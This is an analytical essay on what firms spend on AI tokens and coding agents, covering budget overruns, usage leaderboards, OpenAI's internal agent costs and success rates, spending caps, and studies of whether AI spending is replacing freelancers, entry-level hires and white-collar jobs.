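The simplest explanation for Uber's overrun is a bad forecast. Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, was not surprised by the overrun because Uber would have set its budget in 2025, before anyone could have predicted how popular coding agents would become.

The cost of a single agent task is also hard to predict. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *DigDig* (2026) describes research in which the cost of running the same agent on the same task varied by a factor of up to 30, and models consistently underestimated how many tokens they would use. The random variation matters less for a large firm's annual budget because it averages out over thousands of tasks, but consistent underestimates and a rapid rise in the number of tasks can still cause overruns.

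A firm can exceed its AI budget and still save money. Suppose an engineer costs $100 an hour and uses $1,000 of tokens a month, three times the budgeted amount. The firm comes out ahead only if AI saves the engineer more than ten hours a month, but its finance department sees the same overrun either way.

Some reported bills look like waste or are too extreme to indicate typical costs. Landymore (2026), in *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending*, mentions an employee who spent more than $150,000 in a month. That would cover a month of AI spending for about 9,200 employees at the median paying firm in Ramp's October data. Landymore also repeats a claim that an unnamed company spent $500 million on Claude in one month. That would have been about 13% of Anthropic's average monthly revenue in the second quarter, so the claim needs better evidence than an anonymous story.

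### Rankings by token use

Some companies encouraged waste by ranking employees or teams on how much AI they used. Uber told staff to use AI "as much as possible" and ranked their usage. Amazon had a token leaderboard, and Meta considered AI use in performance reviews.

Meta's "Claudeonomics" leaderboard tracked 85,000 employees who used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. That is about 700 million tokens per employee, as many as 148 agent runs like the bug fix priced earlier would use. At the average price that businesses paid in March, the tokens would have cost about $69 million, or $810 per employee. Meta may have paid less, since very large customers can negotiate discounts.

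Ranking employees by token use rewards those whose agents work inefficiently. In the bug-fix example, an agent that needs 120 steps instead of 60 uses 3.5 times as many tokens and costs 2.6 times as much. Its user would rank higher for the same fix, while a colleague who fixed the bug by hand in two minutes would get no credit.

Some Amazon staff ran unnecessary tasks on the company's in-house AI agent to raise their usage scores, according to a Financial Times report cited by Semafor. David Kryscynski, a professor of strategy at Rutgers University, told Dobson that rewarding token use was like giving every employee a credit card and rewarding whoever ran up the largest balance. He thought companies had chosen this measure because token use was easy to measure and the return on it was not.

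Ranking employees by token use may have had some value at first, because employees who never try a tool can't find out where it helps. But firms could have rewarded them for finding useful applications instead. Amazon and Meta have both dropped their leaderboards, and Dobson says Meta did so because of waste. Token use from early 2026 is therefore a doubtful guide to how much work firms wanted AI to do.

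### What OpenAI's researchers use, and what they get for it

OpenAI is the clearest case of AI bills exceeding pay, at least on paper. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, measures how the company's researchers use coding agents. In October the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The heaviest users reached $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

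Over 250 working days, $2,400 a day comes to $600,000 a year, or $876,000 if researchers' agents used that much every day of the year. The table compares $600,000 with the cost of different workers. The figures for engineers and AI researchers come from two of Tunguz's blog posts, which use pay data from Levels.fyi.

| Worker | Annual cost or pay | AI use as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Average full-time private-sector worker | $108,000 | 5.6 |
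| Software engineer at the 75th percentile | $375,000 | 1.6 |
| Researcher at a leading AI company | $500,000 or more | Up to 1.2 |

In mid-August the median researcher was using just over $600 of AI a day, Fortune reported, or about $150,000 a year. The cost of AI use therefore rose from less than a third of a $500,000 salary to more than the whole salary in about two months. *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson's analysis for Epoch AI, finds a similar pace.

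Some of that growth may not be extra work, because OpenAI values the usage at API prices and the total rises when researchers move to a more expensive model. The earlier bug fix costs $1.57 on GPT-6 Sol and $7.83 on GPT-6 Astra, with the same number of tokens. A researcher who switched from Sol to Astra would appear to use five times as much AI for the same work.

Results also improved, but more slowly than usage grew. OpenAI estimated how often agents completed assigned research tasks without human intervention.

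| Time the task would take a person | Success in March | Success in October |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

The mix of tasks changed between March and October, so besides having better models, researchers may have become better at choosing what to delegate. Success also varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models.

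These figures allow a rough test of whether the agents are worth their list price. If a researcher costs $250 an hour, a three-hour task takes $750 of labour. With a 46% success rate, delegating it saves $345 of labour on average. If each result takes 20 minutes to check, the net gain is about $262 before paying for the AI. The researcher would need to delegate about nine such tasks a day to justify the daily list price of $2,400. Five would be enough at the success rate for monitoring training runs, but the difficult coding would require 23.

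Nine tasks a day is possible for someone who runs several agents at once. More than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers had an average daily peak of at least four agents, and agents ran for an average of about 46 hours (5.7 eight-hour workdays) per researcher per day. Dividing the $2,400 median by those hours gives about $53 an hour, almost the same as the hourly cost of an average American full-time worker. The true figure is probably higher, because the calculation divides a median by an average. Running time is also a poor measure of output, because an agent can spend an hour on an approach that fails.

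The list price is a poor measure of what the agents cost OpenAI. If serving tokens costs OpenAI 15% of the price, as it did Anthropic, on average, in the first half of 2026, the median researcher's use would cost $360 a day, or $90,000 a year. One or two successful delegations a day could justify that expense. But if OpenAI is short of chips, each token its researchers use is one it can't sell, and the cost is closer to what customers would have paid. An outside firm copying OpenAI would pay a supplier's price, less any discount.

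OpenAI also surveyed 101 people, and the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. In a team of ten who each cost $500,000 a year, giving up four people for three months would save $500,000. At list prices, agents for the remaining six would cost $900,000. This rough calculation suggests that respondents valued the agents at less than their list price but far more than the agents probably cost to run. However, the choice was hypothetical, and no respondent had to give up a colleague.

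OpenAI has reasons to use its agents heavily even when they save little labour. It sells them, its staff can find their faults before customers do, and developing the next model sooner may be worth far more than the researchers' salaries. Commenting on the August figures in *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens*, Kelly (2026) wrote that the company seemed willing to pay the price. Bills from other suppliers' staff, or from developers close to a supplier, can be similarly unrepresentative. For example, The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* is about Steinberger, a developer who has joined OpenAI.

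Researchers whom OpenAI interviewed still complained about the agents' judgment and about "AI slop". They said people came up with the ideas they discussed for GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce important ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra. The agents may be worth their cost because they let each researcher try more, even though researchers are still needed. Trying more is worth much less to an accounts department that only needs to process the same invoices each month.

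### Will coding bills overtake developers' pay?

In a spring research paper, Goldman Sachs described a software company whose spending on running AI models was approaching 10% of its engineering payroll and was expected to equal that payroll soon, according to the technology news site The Stack. The bank's analysts had met 30 private and 10 public companies, and reported that many were exceeding their initial budgets "by orders of magnitude". Tech Brew attributed the 10% figure to "some software companies", but The Stack attributes it to one.

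That company's AI bill would have to grow tenfold to match its engineering payroll, assuming the payroll stayed the same. The next table shows how long this would take at three growth rates from the Ramp data described earlier.

| Rate of spending growth | Time from 10% of payroll to 100% |
|---|---|
| Heaviest spenders, January to October: tripled in nine months | 19 months |
| Heaviest spenders, spring to October: up 37% in about six months | 3.7 years |
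| All AI spending on Ramp in October: up 1.65% in a month | 11.7 years |

Based on the trend at the start of the year, it was reasonable to expect AI bills to match payroll soon, but that now looks much less likely for most firms. The fall in token prices also means that the company would need to use far more AI to reach that point. If its average price per token halved, as it did for businesses on Ramp between March and October, the same use would cost 5% of payroll instead of 10%, and the company would have to use 20 times as many tokens for its AI bill to match its payroll.

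In June, Gartner forecast that AI coding costs would overtake developers' salaries by 2028 (Hale, 2026, *Token discipline will not emerge through developer choice alone*). The quotation in the headline suggests that the forecast depends on the assumption that developers will keep choosing expensive models unless their employers stop them. Many employers have since begun to do so.

CloudEagle's figures for Uber can be used to test the forecast. A developer who earns $150,000 a year and uses $2,000 of AI a month costs the employer $24,000 a year in tokens, or 16% of the salary. For AI spending to match the salary by the end of 2028, it would have to rise by about 6% every month from June 2026, or by 11% if it started at $500 a month. Under Uber's cap, a developer with two tools can't spend more than $36,000 a year without permission, which is less than a quarter of the salary.

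Some firms may well reach parity. OpenAI already has at list prices, and the heaviest spenders on Ramp are much of the way there. But the forecast is doubtful for developers in general, because it requires both rapid growth in token use and employers who let the bill rise. Rogelberg reports that Bain's analysts expect a smaller shift, towards operating costs that are 70% headcount and 30% tokens, which would make the AI bill 43% of the cost of staff.

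AI could save a company money even if its AI bill equalled its payroll. It did so for the hypothetical firm in the first section, whose AI bill was nearly twice its payroll.

### How firms reduce their bills

Firms have mostly responded by capping employees' spending, as Uber did, or by moving work to cheaper models. On 1 October, the consultancy Accenture began paying centrally for $29 of Claude use per person each month and charging anything above that to a project, according to a 404 Media report cited in *Our AI agent experience*, an essay by Cohen (2026) with Joe Mohen. Some employees had been spending $500 to $1,000 a month, and one reported losing access. Accenture denies that it has put a firm limit on access. It has a strong reason to watch these costs because more than 65% of its bookings are fixed-price contracts, under which it can't pass a larger token bill on to clients.

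Dobson also reports that Microsoft's Experiences + Devices division ordered an end to its Claude Code licences by 30 June. This is weak evidence that the tool cost more than it saved, because Microsoft sells a competing product, GitHub Copilot, and had reason to move its developers to it regardless of cost.

Caps work best when they apply to the few people who spend most of the money. Accenture found that in nearly every deployment it examined, fewer than 10% of users and workflows accounted for the vast majority of the bill. Suppose 900 employees each use $6 of AI a month, which Cohen gives as typical for an office worker asking 30 questions a day, and 100 others each use $1,000. Banning AI for the 900 would cut the $105,400 monthly bill by 5%, while capping the 100 at $500 each would cut it by 47%. The heavy users may also get the most from AI, so the firm needs to know what they use it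 for before it sets the cap.

Routing is more selective. Software sends each request to the cheapest model that can do the job, or the firm makes a cheap model the default and lets employees choose a stronger one when needed. The earlier agent run costs $4.38 on Claude Fable 5.1 and $1.57 on Sonnet 5.5, so a firm that moved half its runs from Fable to Sonnet would cut its bill by 32%. But each switched run saves only $2.81. If the task takes a person two hours at $60 an hour, the switch loses money when the cheaper model's success rate is more than 2.3 percentage points lower.

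Tunguz says that when his own AI spending passed an annual rate of $100,000, he moved his work to an open-source model, which performed identically at 12% of the cost. The move took a weekend, but he already had six months of past tasks to test the new model on. A firm without such records would have to build a test first or risk discovering the cheaper model's mistakes in live work.

Evidence from larger groups of firms is mixed. Businesses on Ramp shifted some of their token use away from frontier models in late summer, but the most advanced models' share of token spending rose again in October. The heaviest spenders also spent more per employee in October than in spring, after news of the caps had spread. Controls may have slowed the growth of AI bills, but their effect is hard to separate from those of falling prices, caching and changes in demand.

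### The case against rationing

Cohen and Mohen argue that companies should not ration AI. They say managers should compare the cost of a finished piece of work with and without AI instead of setting a token limit for each employee. In their view, a company that falls behind its competitors may not recover, whereas it can make up for overspending in the next quarter.

Their main example is a website for which an agency had quoted $60,000. Three employees who had never built a website finished it in three days, using a few hundred dollars of tokens. At $54 an hour, their labour would have cost about $3,900, bringing the total to less than a tenth of the quote. In another case, the company had planned to hire several entry-level marketing staff at about $60,000 each. It instead hired one person at a considerably higher salary, who also built software for analysing customers' operations.

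They are right to compare the cost of finished work, as the saving formula does. If a limit of $29 had stopped the website, the company would have saved a few hundred dollars and lost about $56,000. Rationing can also waste employees' time. Accenture has written that some of its environments receive hundreds of requests a day to lift individual limits. If 300 requests each took an employee and a manager ten minutes in total, they would take 50 hours of work a day, or $2,700 at the average private-sector labour cost.

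The examples are weaker evidence that firms should remove all limits. Cohen runs a company called AI Economics and Mohen chairs a robotics company, and both picked successful projects as their examples. They don't count failed projects, or the cost of maintaining a website that nobody on the team knows how to build by hand. The agency's quote may also have been high. Large benefits from some uses of AI don't justify others, such as the pointless tasks that Amazon's employees reportedly ran to climb a leaderboard.

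A cap that employees can exceed with permission avoids much of the loss that Cohen and Mohen fear, if someone answers requests quickly. Uber's limit of $1,500 per tool would have covered the website's tokens several times over.

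## Whether AI spending is replacing workers

The clearest sign that AI is replacing workers would be a firm spending more on AI and less on payroll, recruitment or contractors while producing the same output. Suppose a support department answers 600,000 queries a year with 100 employees. If it answers as many the next year with 80 employees and a new AI system, and the employees work no harder, the AI has replaced 20 people. A large AI bill alone isn't evidence of replacement, because the AI may be doing work that the firm wouldn't otherwise have paid people to do.

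Few sources record AI spending, staff and output together, so each pattern in the data has more than one explanation. Ramp's data show what a firm pays for AI but not what it produces, while payroll records count a firm's workers without showing whether it buys AI.

| Pattern | How AI could be replacing workers | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| AI spending rises, freelance spending falls | AI does the freelancers' tasks | The projects ended, or new employees took over the work |
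| AI spending rises, hiring slows | AI does what new recruits would have done | High interest rates, weak sales or too much hiring earlier |
| AI spending rises, payroll falls | AI does the work of people who left | The firm cut jobs to pay for AI, or moved them abroad |
| AI spending and headcount both rise | The firm would have hired even more people without AI | A growing firm buys more of everything, or AI made expansion profitable |

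### Freelancers and AI suppliers

The closest test so far concerns freelancers. In *Payrolls to Prompts*, Stevens (2026) used Ramp's records to track what firms paid OpenAI, Anthropic and freelance marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr from 2021 to 2025. The study covers firms that used a marketplace in each of the first two quarters of 2022, before ChatGPT came out.

The marketplaces' share of these firms' spending fell from 0.66% in late 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025. The two AI suppliers' share rose from zero to 2.85%. More than half of the firms that paid a marketplace in the second quarter of 2022 did not pay one in the same quarter of 2025.

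These trends could be unrelated, so Stevens compared firms that had relied on freelancers to different degrees. A firm that spends heavily on freelancers has more to gain from AI that can do their work. If AI is replacing freelancers, such a firm should buy more AI than others and make larger cuts to its freelance spending. Comparing changes between firms removes the effect of anything that affected them all equally, such as a slow economy.

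The most exposed firms had put at least 75% of their spending into freelance marketplaces in the second quarter of 2022. By the third quarter of 2025, AI's share of their spending had risen by 0.8 percentage points relative to the least exposed firms, and the marketplaces' share had fallen by 15 points. Stevens estimates the most exposed firms spent 3 cents more on AI for each dollar they cut from freelance work. For firms that had put 50% to 75% of their spending into marketplaces, the estimate is 30 cents, and Stevens thinks the true figure is between the two.

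The 3-cent estimate for the most exposed firms is only approximate. Dividing 0.8 by 15 gives about 5 cents, and the paper's claim of a 20- to 25-fold saving implies 4 or 5 cents. But even 30 cents would leave a large saving.

Those cents cover only the bill for AI models. Stevens notes that the data exclude spending on infrastructure and on engineers who build and maintain AI systems. They also exclude the time employees spend writing prompts and checking results. If a firm cuts $1,000 of freelance work and spends $30 on AI, it appears to save $970. If its employees spend ten hours prompting and checking at $54 an hour, the saving falls to $430, and after 18 hours it is gone. If AI costs 30 cents per dollar of freelance work cut, rather than 3, the saving disappears after 13 hours.

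The design also tends to exaggerate the decline in freelance work. Because every firm in the sample used freelancers in early 2022, the study counts firms that later stopped but not firms that later started. Freelance projects end, so some firms would have stopped without AI. A firm with 75% of its spending on freelancers is also unusual, and that share was likely to fall as the firm began paying for other things. Stevens found a hint of this problem: the most exposed firms' freelance share had already fallen between late 2021 and the first half of 2022. The later fall was much larger and lasted, which makes it harder to dismiss.

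Even if AI caused the entire decline in the marketplaces' share, replacing freelancers from these marketplaces would account for only about a twentieth of what these firms spent on AI. The marketplaces' share fell by 0.52 points. At 30 cents of AI spending for each dollar no longer spent on the marketplaces, that fall would account for about 0.16 points of AI's 2.85% share.

Freelance work is also easier to replace than a salaried job. Ramp's *AI's first substitution* points out that firms can let a contract expire without paying severance, and that they usually hire freelancers for defined tasks, such as designing a logo, that require little knowledge of the firm. An employee who writes the same kind of article as a freelancer may also attend meetings, answer colleagues' questions and know which customers are difficult, so the firm would still need someone for the rest of the job if AI wrote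 the articles.

*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) gives a similar warning about studies of freelance platforms, which cover a small part of the labour market and leave out how teams and firms adjust. Stevens cites research in which demand for freelancers fell by 20% to 50% in writing, translation and other skills that AI can replace, but held steady or grew in machine-learning programming and chatbot development.

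### Hiring after firms adopt AI

Firms that spend heavily on AI have hired more employees. Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026), in *A New Look at AI’s Impact on Jobs*, linked Ramp's payment records to workforce data that Revelio Labs compiles from online professional profiles. Their sample covers 21,559 American firms from January 2021 to February 2026. They counted a firm as having adopted AI from the first of three consecutive months in which it spent at least $100 on AI.

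Kharazian and colleagues compared firms that had adopted AI with firms that adopted it later, using only the months before the later firms started. Comparing adopters with firms that never bought AI would have been misleading, because adopters were growing faster than other firms even before they bought any. The researchers also split adopters by AI spending per employee in the first three months, and compared each group only with later adopters at the same spending level.

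| | Never adopted | Low spenders | High spenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | 15,926 | 3,969 | 1,664 |
| Average headcount | 104 | 193 | 27 |
| Median headcount growth in the year before adoption | 1.6% (2024) | 5.4% | 8.9% |
| Early AI spending per employee per month | – | $2.78 | $33.67 |
| Effect on headcount over 24 months | – | −0.6% (not significant) | +10.2% |

Among high spenders, headcount was 2% higher than in the comparison group after three months, 21% higher after a year and 32% higher after 18 months. The 10.2% figure is an average over the whole two years. Headcount rose by 12.0% in entry-level jobs and by 6.3% in customer service, where AI should be able to replace people.

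The comparison with later adopters removes lasting differences between firms, but it can't rule out that firms buy AI just as they begin to expand. A start-up that has just raised money may hire ten people and buy AI tools in the same month, while the start-up it is compared with won't raise money until next year and has done neither yet. About a third of adopters had venture capital backing, compared with a tenth of firms that never adopted.

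Some of the results suggest that AI may not have caused the high spenders' hiring. In three of the 11 months tested before adoption, their headcount already differed significantly from the comparison group's, and chance would usually produce at most one such month. The effect is also suspiciously large. A typical high spender had 27 employees and initially spent about $900 a month on AI. A 10.2% increase in headcount is nearly three more employees, who would cost about $28,500 a month at the group's average salary. AI could have made that much expansion worthwhile, but it seems more likely that ambitious firms hired people and also bought AI.

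When Kharazian and colleagues analysed sectors separately, the increase was statistically significant only in information, which includes software and media firms. Coding agents are most useful there, so AI may have helped these firms grow. Start-up funding may also explain the increase, because it can pay for both AI and staff.

The study is good evidence that heavy AI spending and growing headcount often go together. It doesn't justify the paper's advice to be sceptical when chief executives blame layoffs on AI, because the firms that grew had 27 employees on average, and their growth is weak evidence about a company that lays off thousands. The study also doesn't conflict with the freelance study. A growing firm might stop using freelancers because it has hired someone to do the work, in which case part of the fall in freelance spending would have nothing to do with AI.

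*AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026), by contrast, finds that firms adopting AI shifted their demand from entry-level work towards people with advanced degrees, more industry experience and knowledge of the firm, even though AI can help novices most on individual tasks. The paper combines records of when firms adopted AI with purchasing cycles set in advance, so that the timing of adoption depends less on whether a firm is growing.

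That design deals better with the problem of growing firms, but as the paper acknowledges, its results still apply to individual firms rather than the whole economy. If a firm uses AI to win customers from a rival, it may hire 20 people while the rival lays off 30. A study of adopters would record growth, even though total employment fell by ten.

### What executives expect

In the Atlanta Fed's March 2026 survey, executives expected AI to reduce hiring slightly over the next 12 months. Barrero and colleagues report an expected reduction of 0.8% for workers with college degrees and 1.1% for those without. In professional and business services, the expected reduction for workers without degrees was 1.8%. Manufacturers expected to need 1.0% fewer graduates, while retailers and wholesalers expected to need 1.2% fewer.

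A 1% cut in hiring affects far fewer jobs than a 1% cut in staff. If a firm with 1,000 employees normally recruits 200 people a year, hiring 1% fewer means two fewer recruits, or 0.2% of its workforce. The survey asked about "hiring levels", but Barrero and colleagues also describe the answers as changes in demand for workers, so some executives may have been thinking of total staff. In an earlier survey, American executives expected AI to lower headcount by 1.2% over three years.

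Savings on that scale would not pay for the AI. Expected spending in 2026 averages $2,068 per employee, or 1.9% of the cost of a full-time worker, so a firm spending that much would need 1.9% fewer workers to recover it from wages alone. More than half of the executives expected to spend at most $200 per employee, and a firm spending $200 would need only 0.2% fewer workers. Heavy spenders must therefore expect most of the benefit to come from extra output, or from staff reductions they have not yet planned.

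Barrero and colleagues think the survey makes AI's effect on employment look worse than it will be, because it leaves out jobs at firms that don't exist yet and the extra demand that higher productivity would create. But executives may be reluctant to forecast cuts, or may not know what their departments will do. The expected effects are at least consistent with what executives say has happened so far. In *Firm Data on AI* (2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, nine in ten said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years.

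### What weekend use can reveal

Stevens and Kharazian inferred from the Ramp data described earlier that employees supervise most AI use. In that data, Sunday's share of tokens fell from 9.8% to 6.3%, close to its 6.5% share of card transactions. One might expect more weekend use if agents were doing whole jobs without people.

The data are consistent with a good deal of autonomous work. An agent that runs around the clock uses a seventh of its tokens on Sunday. If all Sunday use came from such agents, they would account for 44% of the week's tokens, which is the upper limit. If people did 3% of their own AI use on Sunday, the agents' share would be about 29%. It would be close to zero only if people's use of AI fell at weekends no more than card spending does. However, the upper limit was 69% in late 2025, and its decline is evidence against the idea that agents running day and night are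 taking over.

Agents that work only when work arrives are harder to detect. Stevens and Kharazian published the test in a newsletter, and one reader objected that most work arrives on weekdays. If suppliers send their invoices on weekdays, an agent that processes every invoice without help will also be busiest then. The reader suggested recording who started each run and who acted on the result, which would measure supervision directly.

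The fall since 2025 could also come from a change in the mix of customers. Early heavy users were often developers at start-ups, some of whom work on Sundays, and larger firms with regular office hours may have joined them later. Customer support would be a better place to look for autonomous agents, because shoppers also ask about their parcels at weekends. Support teams' share of AI spending rose sharply only in the months to October, so much of the increase came too late to affect the third-quarter figure.

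AI can also replace workers while people supervise it. If one developer supervises four agents and the firm leaves two vacancies unfilled as a result, AI has replaced two workers, even though all of its tokens are used during office hours. The weekend test is therefore much better evidence of how people use AI than of how many people firms need.

### The missing white-collar jobs

AI's effect on employment may be hard to see in layoffs because firms are leaving vacancies unfilled. The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US estimated in November 2026 that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if pre-pandemic growth had continued. Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs* that white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers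 wrote that firms had never hired the missing workers, rather than laying them off.

The estimate compares about 31.9 million actual jobs with the 33.4 million there would have been if employment had followed its 2005–19 trend. More than half of the gap is growth that did not happen, and the size of the gap depends on the assumed trend. If white-collar employment would have grown 0.3 percentage points a year more slowly after 2019 anyway, the 1.5 million gap would shrink by nearly half.

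The timing also makes it unlikely that AI explains the whole gap. White-collar employment peaked about five months after ChatGPT came out, when few firms had changed how they worked. The researchers say that higher interest rates and the reversal of heavy pandemic hiring may have contributed. Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026) gives a similar mix of causes for job losses in finance, information and professional services, whose output kept growing. Rising output with fewer workers is consistent with AI replacing them, but a firm that hired too many people in 2021 could also cut staff without producing less.

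Entry-level vacancies are more suggestive of replacement. In industries where AI use is widespread, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average, while the share in the economy as a whole hardly changed. An interest-rate rise could produce the same pattern if the industries that use AI most, such as software, also depend most on cheap borrowing.

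As a rough upper limit, firms would be saving $162 billion a year in wages if AI had replaced all 1.5 million missing workers and each would have cost $108,000 a year. That is well below the $280 billion that Barrero and colleagues expect firms to spend on AI in 2026. To match that spending, the missing workers would have to cost about $187,000 each, which is too high for the average office worker. Reductions in American white-collar jobs are therefore not enough to pay for the AI, though firms may still be getting their money's worth through extra output.

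### Young workers in exposed jobs

Payroll records give more detail about which workers are missing. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied firms that use the payroll company ADP. Their main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and has 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. They combined this data with the exposure ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, described earlier.

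Total employment at these firms rose by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI, so there was no sign of widespread job losses. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the most exposed two fifths of jobs and rose by about 10% in the rest. Their employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). Older workers showed no comparable gap.

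The gap grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. It came mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, as in the Burning Glass estimate, and was concentrated in jobs where people use AI to automate tasks. Employment was flat or rising in jobs where people mainly use AI to help them work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is better at replacing knowledge written down in textbooks and procedures, which new graduates have, than knowledge that comes from experience.

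The 19% gap may overstate the share of young workers' jobs that AI eliminated. When someone who can't find work as a programmer takes a less exposed job, employment falls in one group and rises in the other, and both changes widen the gap. If two groups start with 100 workers each and ten move from one to the other, the gap is 18% although nobody is unemployed. This may have happened in the sample, where total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only about 2%.

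High interest rates explain the employment gap for young workers less well than they explain the white-collar total. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the researchers' own summary, notes that the gap kept widening long after rates peaked. The gap also remains when they exclude technology firms and computer jobs. But it shrinks when they account for education, some of the differences between jobs began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore present the results as early warning signs, not as proof that AI caused the decline.

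Their study also has no record of which employers bought AI. A firm that spends nothing on AI counts as exposed if it employs programmers, so the results can't show that AI spending and hiring moved in opposite directions at the same firm. Kharazian and colleagues do know which firms bought AI, and they found more entry-level hiring. Both studies may be right about their own samples. ADP's sample leans towards large employers and has few firms with fewer than ten workers, while Ramp's high spenders are mostly small and many are start-ups. Kharazian and colleagues also define entry-level work by seniority, not age, so their entry-level workers may be 26 or older.

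### Studies that find no effect on employment

Several studies of adoption find no job losses. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers and 7,000 workplaces to official records and found that, two years after ChatGPT came out, AI chatbots had no measurable effect on earnings or hours. Their results ruled out average effects larger than 2%. Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues studied more than 12,000 firms in the European Union and the United States and found that AI raised labour productivity by 4% without reducing employment. To separate AI's effect from the tendency of better firms to adopt it, they used the adoption rates of similar American firms to predict adoption in Europe.

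*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) found no large fall in headcount up to 2025 among big American companies that adopted AI. Outside the technology sector, average headcount was about the same whether firms used a lot of AI or a little. Layoffs may still come later, according to the paper.

These results are strong evidence against large average job losses in the first years of generative AI, though an average can hide a large change in a small group. Suppose workers aged 22 to 25 make up 8% of the staff in exposed jobs. If firms employed 19% fewer of them and nobody else was affected, total staff would fall by 1.5%, which is within the range the Danish results allow. Studies that follow existing workers can also miss people firms never hired. The Danish data end in 2024, before firms had agents that could finish long tasks by themselves.

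Employers might also respond by paying people less. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, compared 321 occupations by how much people used Claude for their tasks. They found no effect on employment but a 6.7% decline in real wage growth in the occupations with the most use, concentrated among low earners. This conflicts with Brynjolfsson and colleagues' finding that firms had adjusted employment and not base pay. AI probably doesn't explain all of the 24.3% decline that Edlich and Slok found for service workers, because the decline is so large and low earners' pay rose unusually fast just after the pandemic and then slowed.

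### Layoffs, AI budgets and rehiring

Public attention goes mostly to layoffs, and companies often mention AI when they announce them. HCAMag's *Companies spending most on AI are hiring faster than everyone else* lists Snap, Cisco and Block as examples, and notes that Oracle cut 21,000 positions. But a company can cite AI either because AI now does the employees' work or because the company wants to spend their wages on AI.

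Replacing workers with AI looks the same in a firm's accounts as cutting jobs for other reasons while spending more on AI. Suppose a software company lays off 100 people who cost $15 million a year and raises its AI spending by $15 million. If AI now does their work, the company has replaced labour but saved nothing. If the company closed the product they worked on and spent the money on training a model, AI has not replaced them. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing what happened to the work. It may have passed to AI, to the remaining employees or to contractors abroad, or the company may have stopped doing it.

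Intuit, which makes accounting software, is a fairly clear example of a company moving money towards AI. In July 2024 it laid off about 1,800 employees and said it would hire about as many, mainly in engineering, product and customer-facing jobs, while it invested more in AI. Its payroll therefore didn't have to fall much, if at all. Oracle may be a larger example, because it has borrowed heavily to build data centres for AI customers, and lower payroll costs would help pay for those centres. The size of a layoff alone doesn't show how much of the work AI took over.

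Some companies that use a lot of AI give other reasons for cutting jobs. Amazon said it was cutting 16,000 corporate jobs to remove layers of bureaucracy, according to *White-collar payrolls have now contracted for 31 straight months* (2026). These stated reasons are weak evidence of whether AI is replacing workers. A company may tell investors that AI has made it efficient rather than admit that it hired too many people, or it may avoid mentioning AI to protect its reputation.

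A few firms have replaced people with AI and then changed their minds. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in early 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said too much attention to cost had lowered the quality of service, and Klarna began recruiting people again while keeping the assistant. Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced in July 2025 that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot. It withdrew the cuts the next month and admitted it still needed the jobs. The employees' union said calls had been increasing.

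These firms overestimated the success rate in the saving formula or left out the cost of bad answers given to customers. A reversal also adds costs that the formula doesn't include. If an employee costs $5,000 a month, severance is three months' wages, and recruiting and training a replacement costs another $15,000, the firm has to go six months without that employee to break even. If it rehires sooner, it loses money, even if the AI was free and did all of the employee's work.

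## What productivity and GDP figures can and cannot show

A firm can save money with AI without a visible effect on national statistics. Building data centres, meanwhile, raises GDP whether or not the firms that use AI gain from it. Reports that AI has raised GDP, or has failed to raise productivity, are therefore weak evidence about whether replacing labour with AI saves money.

### What happens to an hour saved

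Suppose an employee works 40 hours a week and spends eight of them writing reports. If AI cuts the writing time by 30%, it saves 2.4 hours, or 6% of the week. That is the most the firm can gain in hours. The table shows what happens to those 2.4 hours in a hypothetical firm.

| What happens | Hours saved per employee | Share of the week |
|---|---|---|
| AI cuts eight hours of writing by 30% | 2.4 | 6.0% |
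| Employees spend 0.8 hours checking the drafts | 1.6 | 4.0% |
| They spend 0.4 hours redoing the bad ones | 1.2 | 3.0% |
| Only half the employees use AI | 0.6 | 1.5% |
| They put half the free time to productive use | 0.3 | 0.75% |

The assumption that half the employees use AI is generous. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed American workers and found that they use AI in many occupations and tasks, but that in most of them fewer than half of the workers do.

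The last row matters because official statistics compare output with hours worked. If the employee uses the saved time to work at a gentler pace, the firm still reports 40 hours and the same output, so its measured productivity doesn't change.

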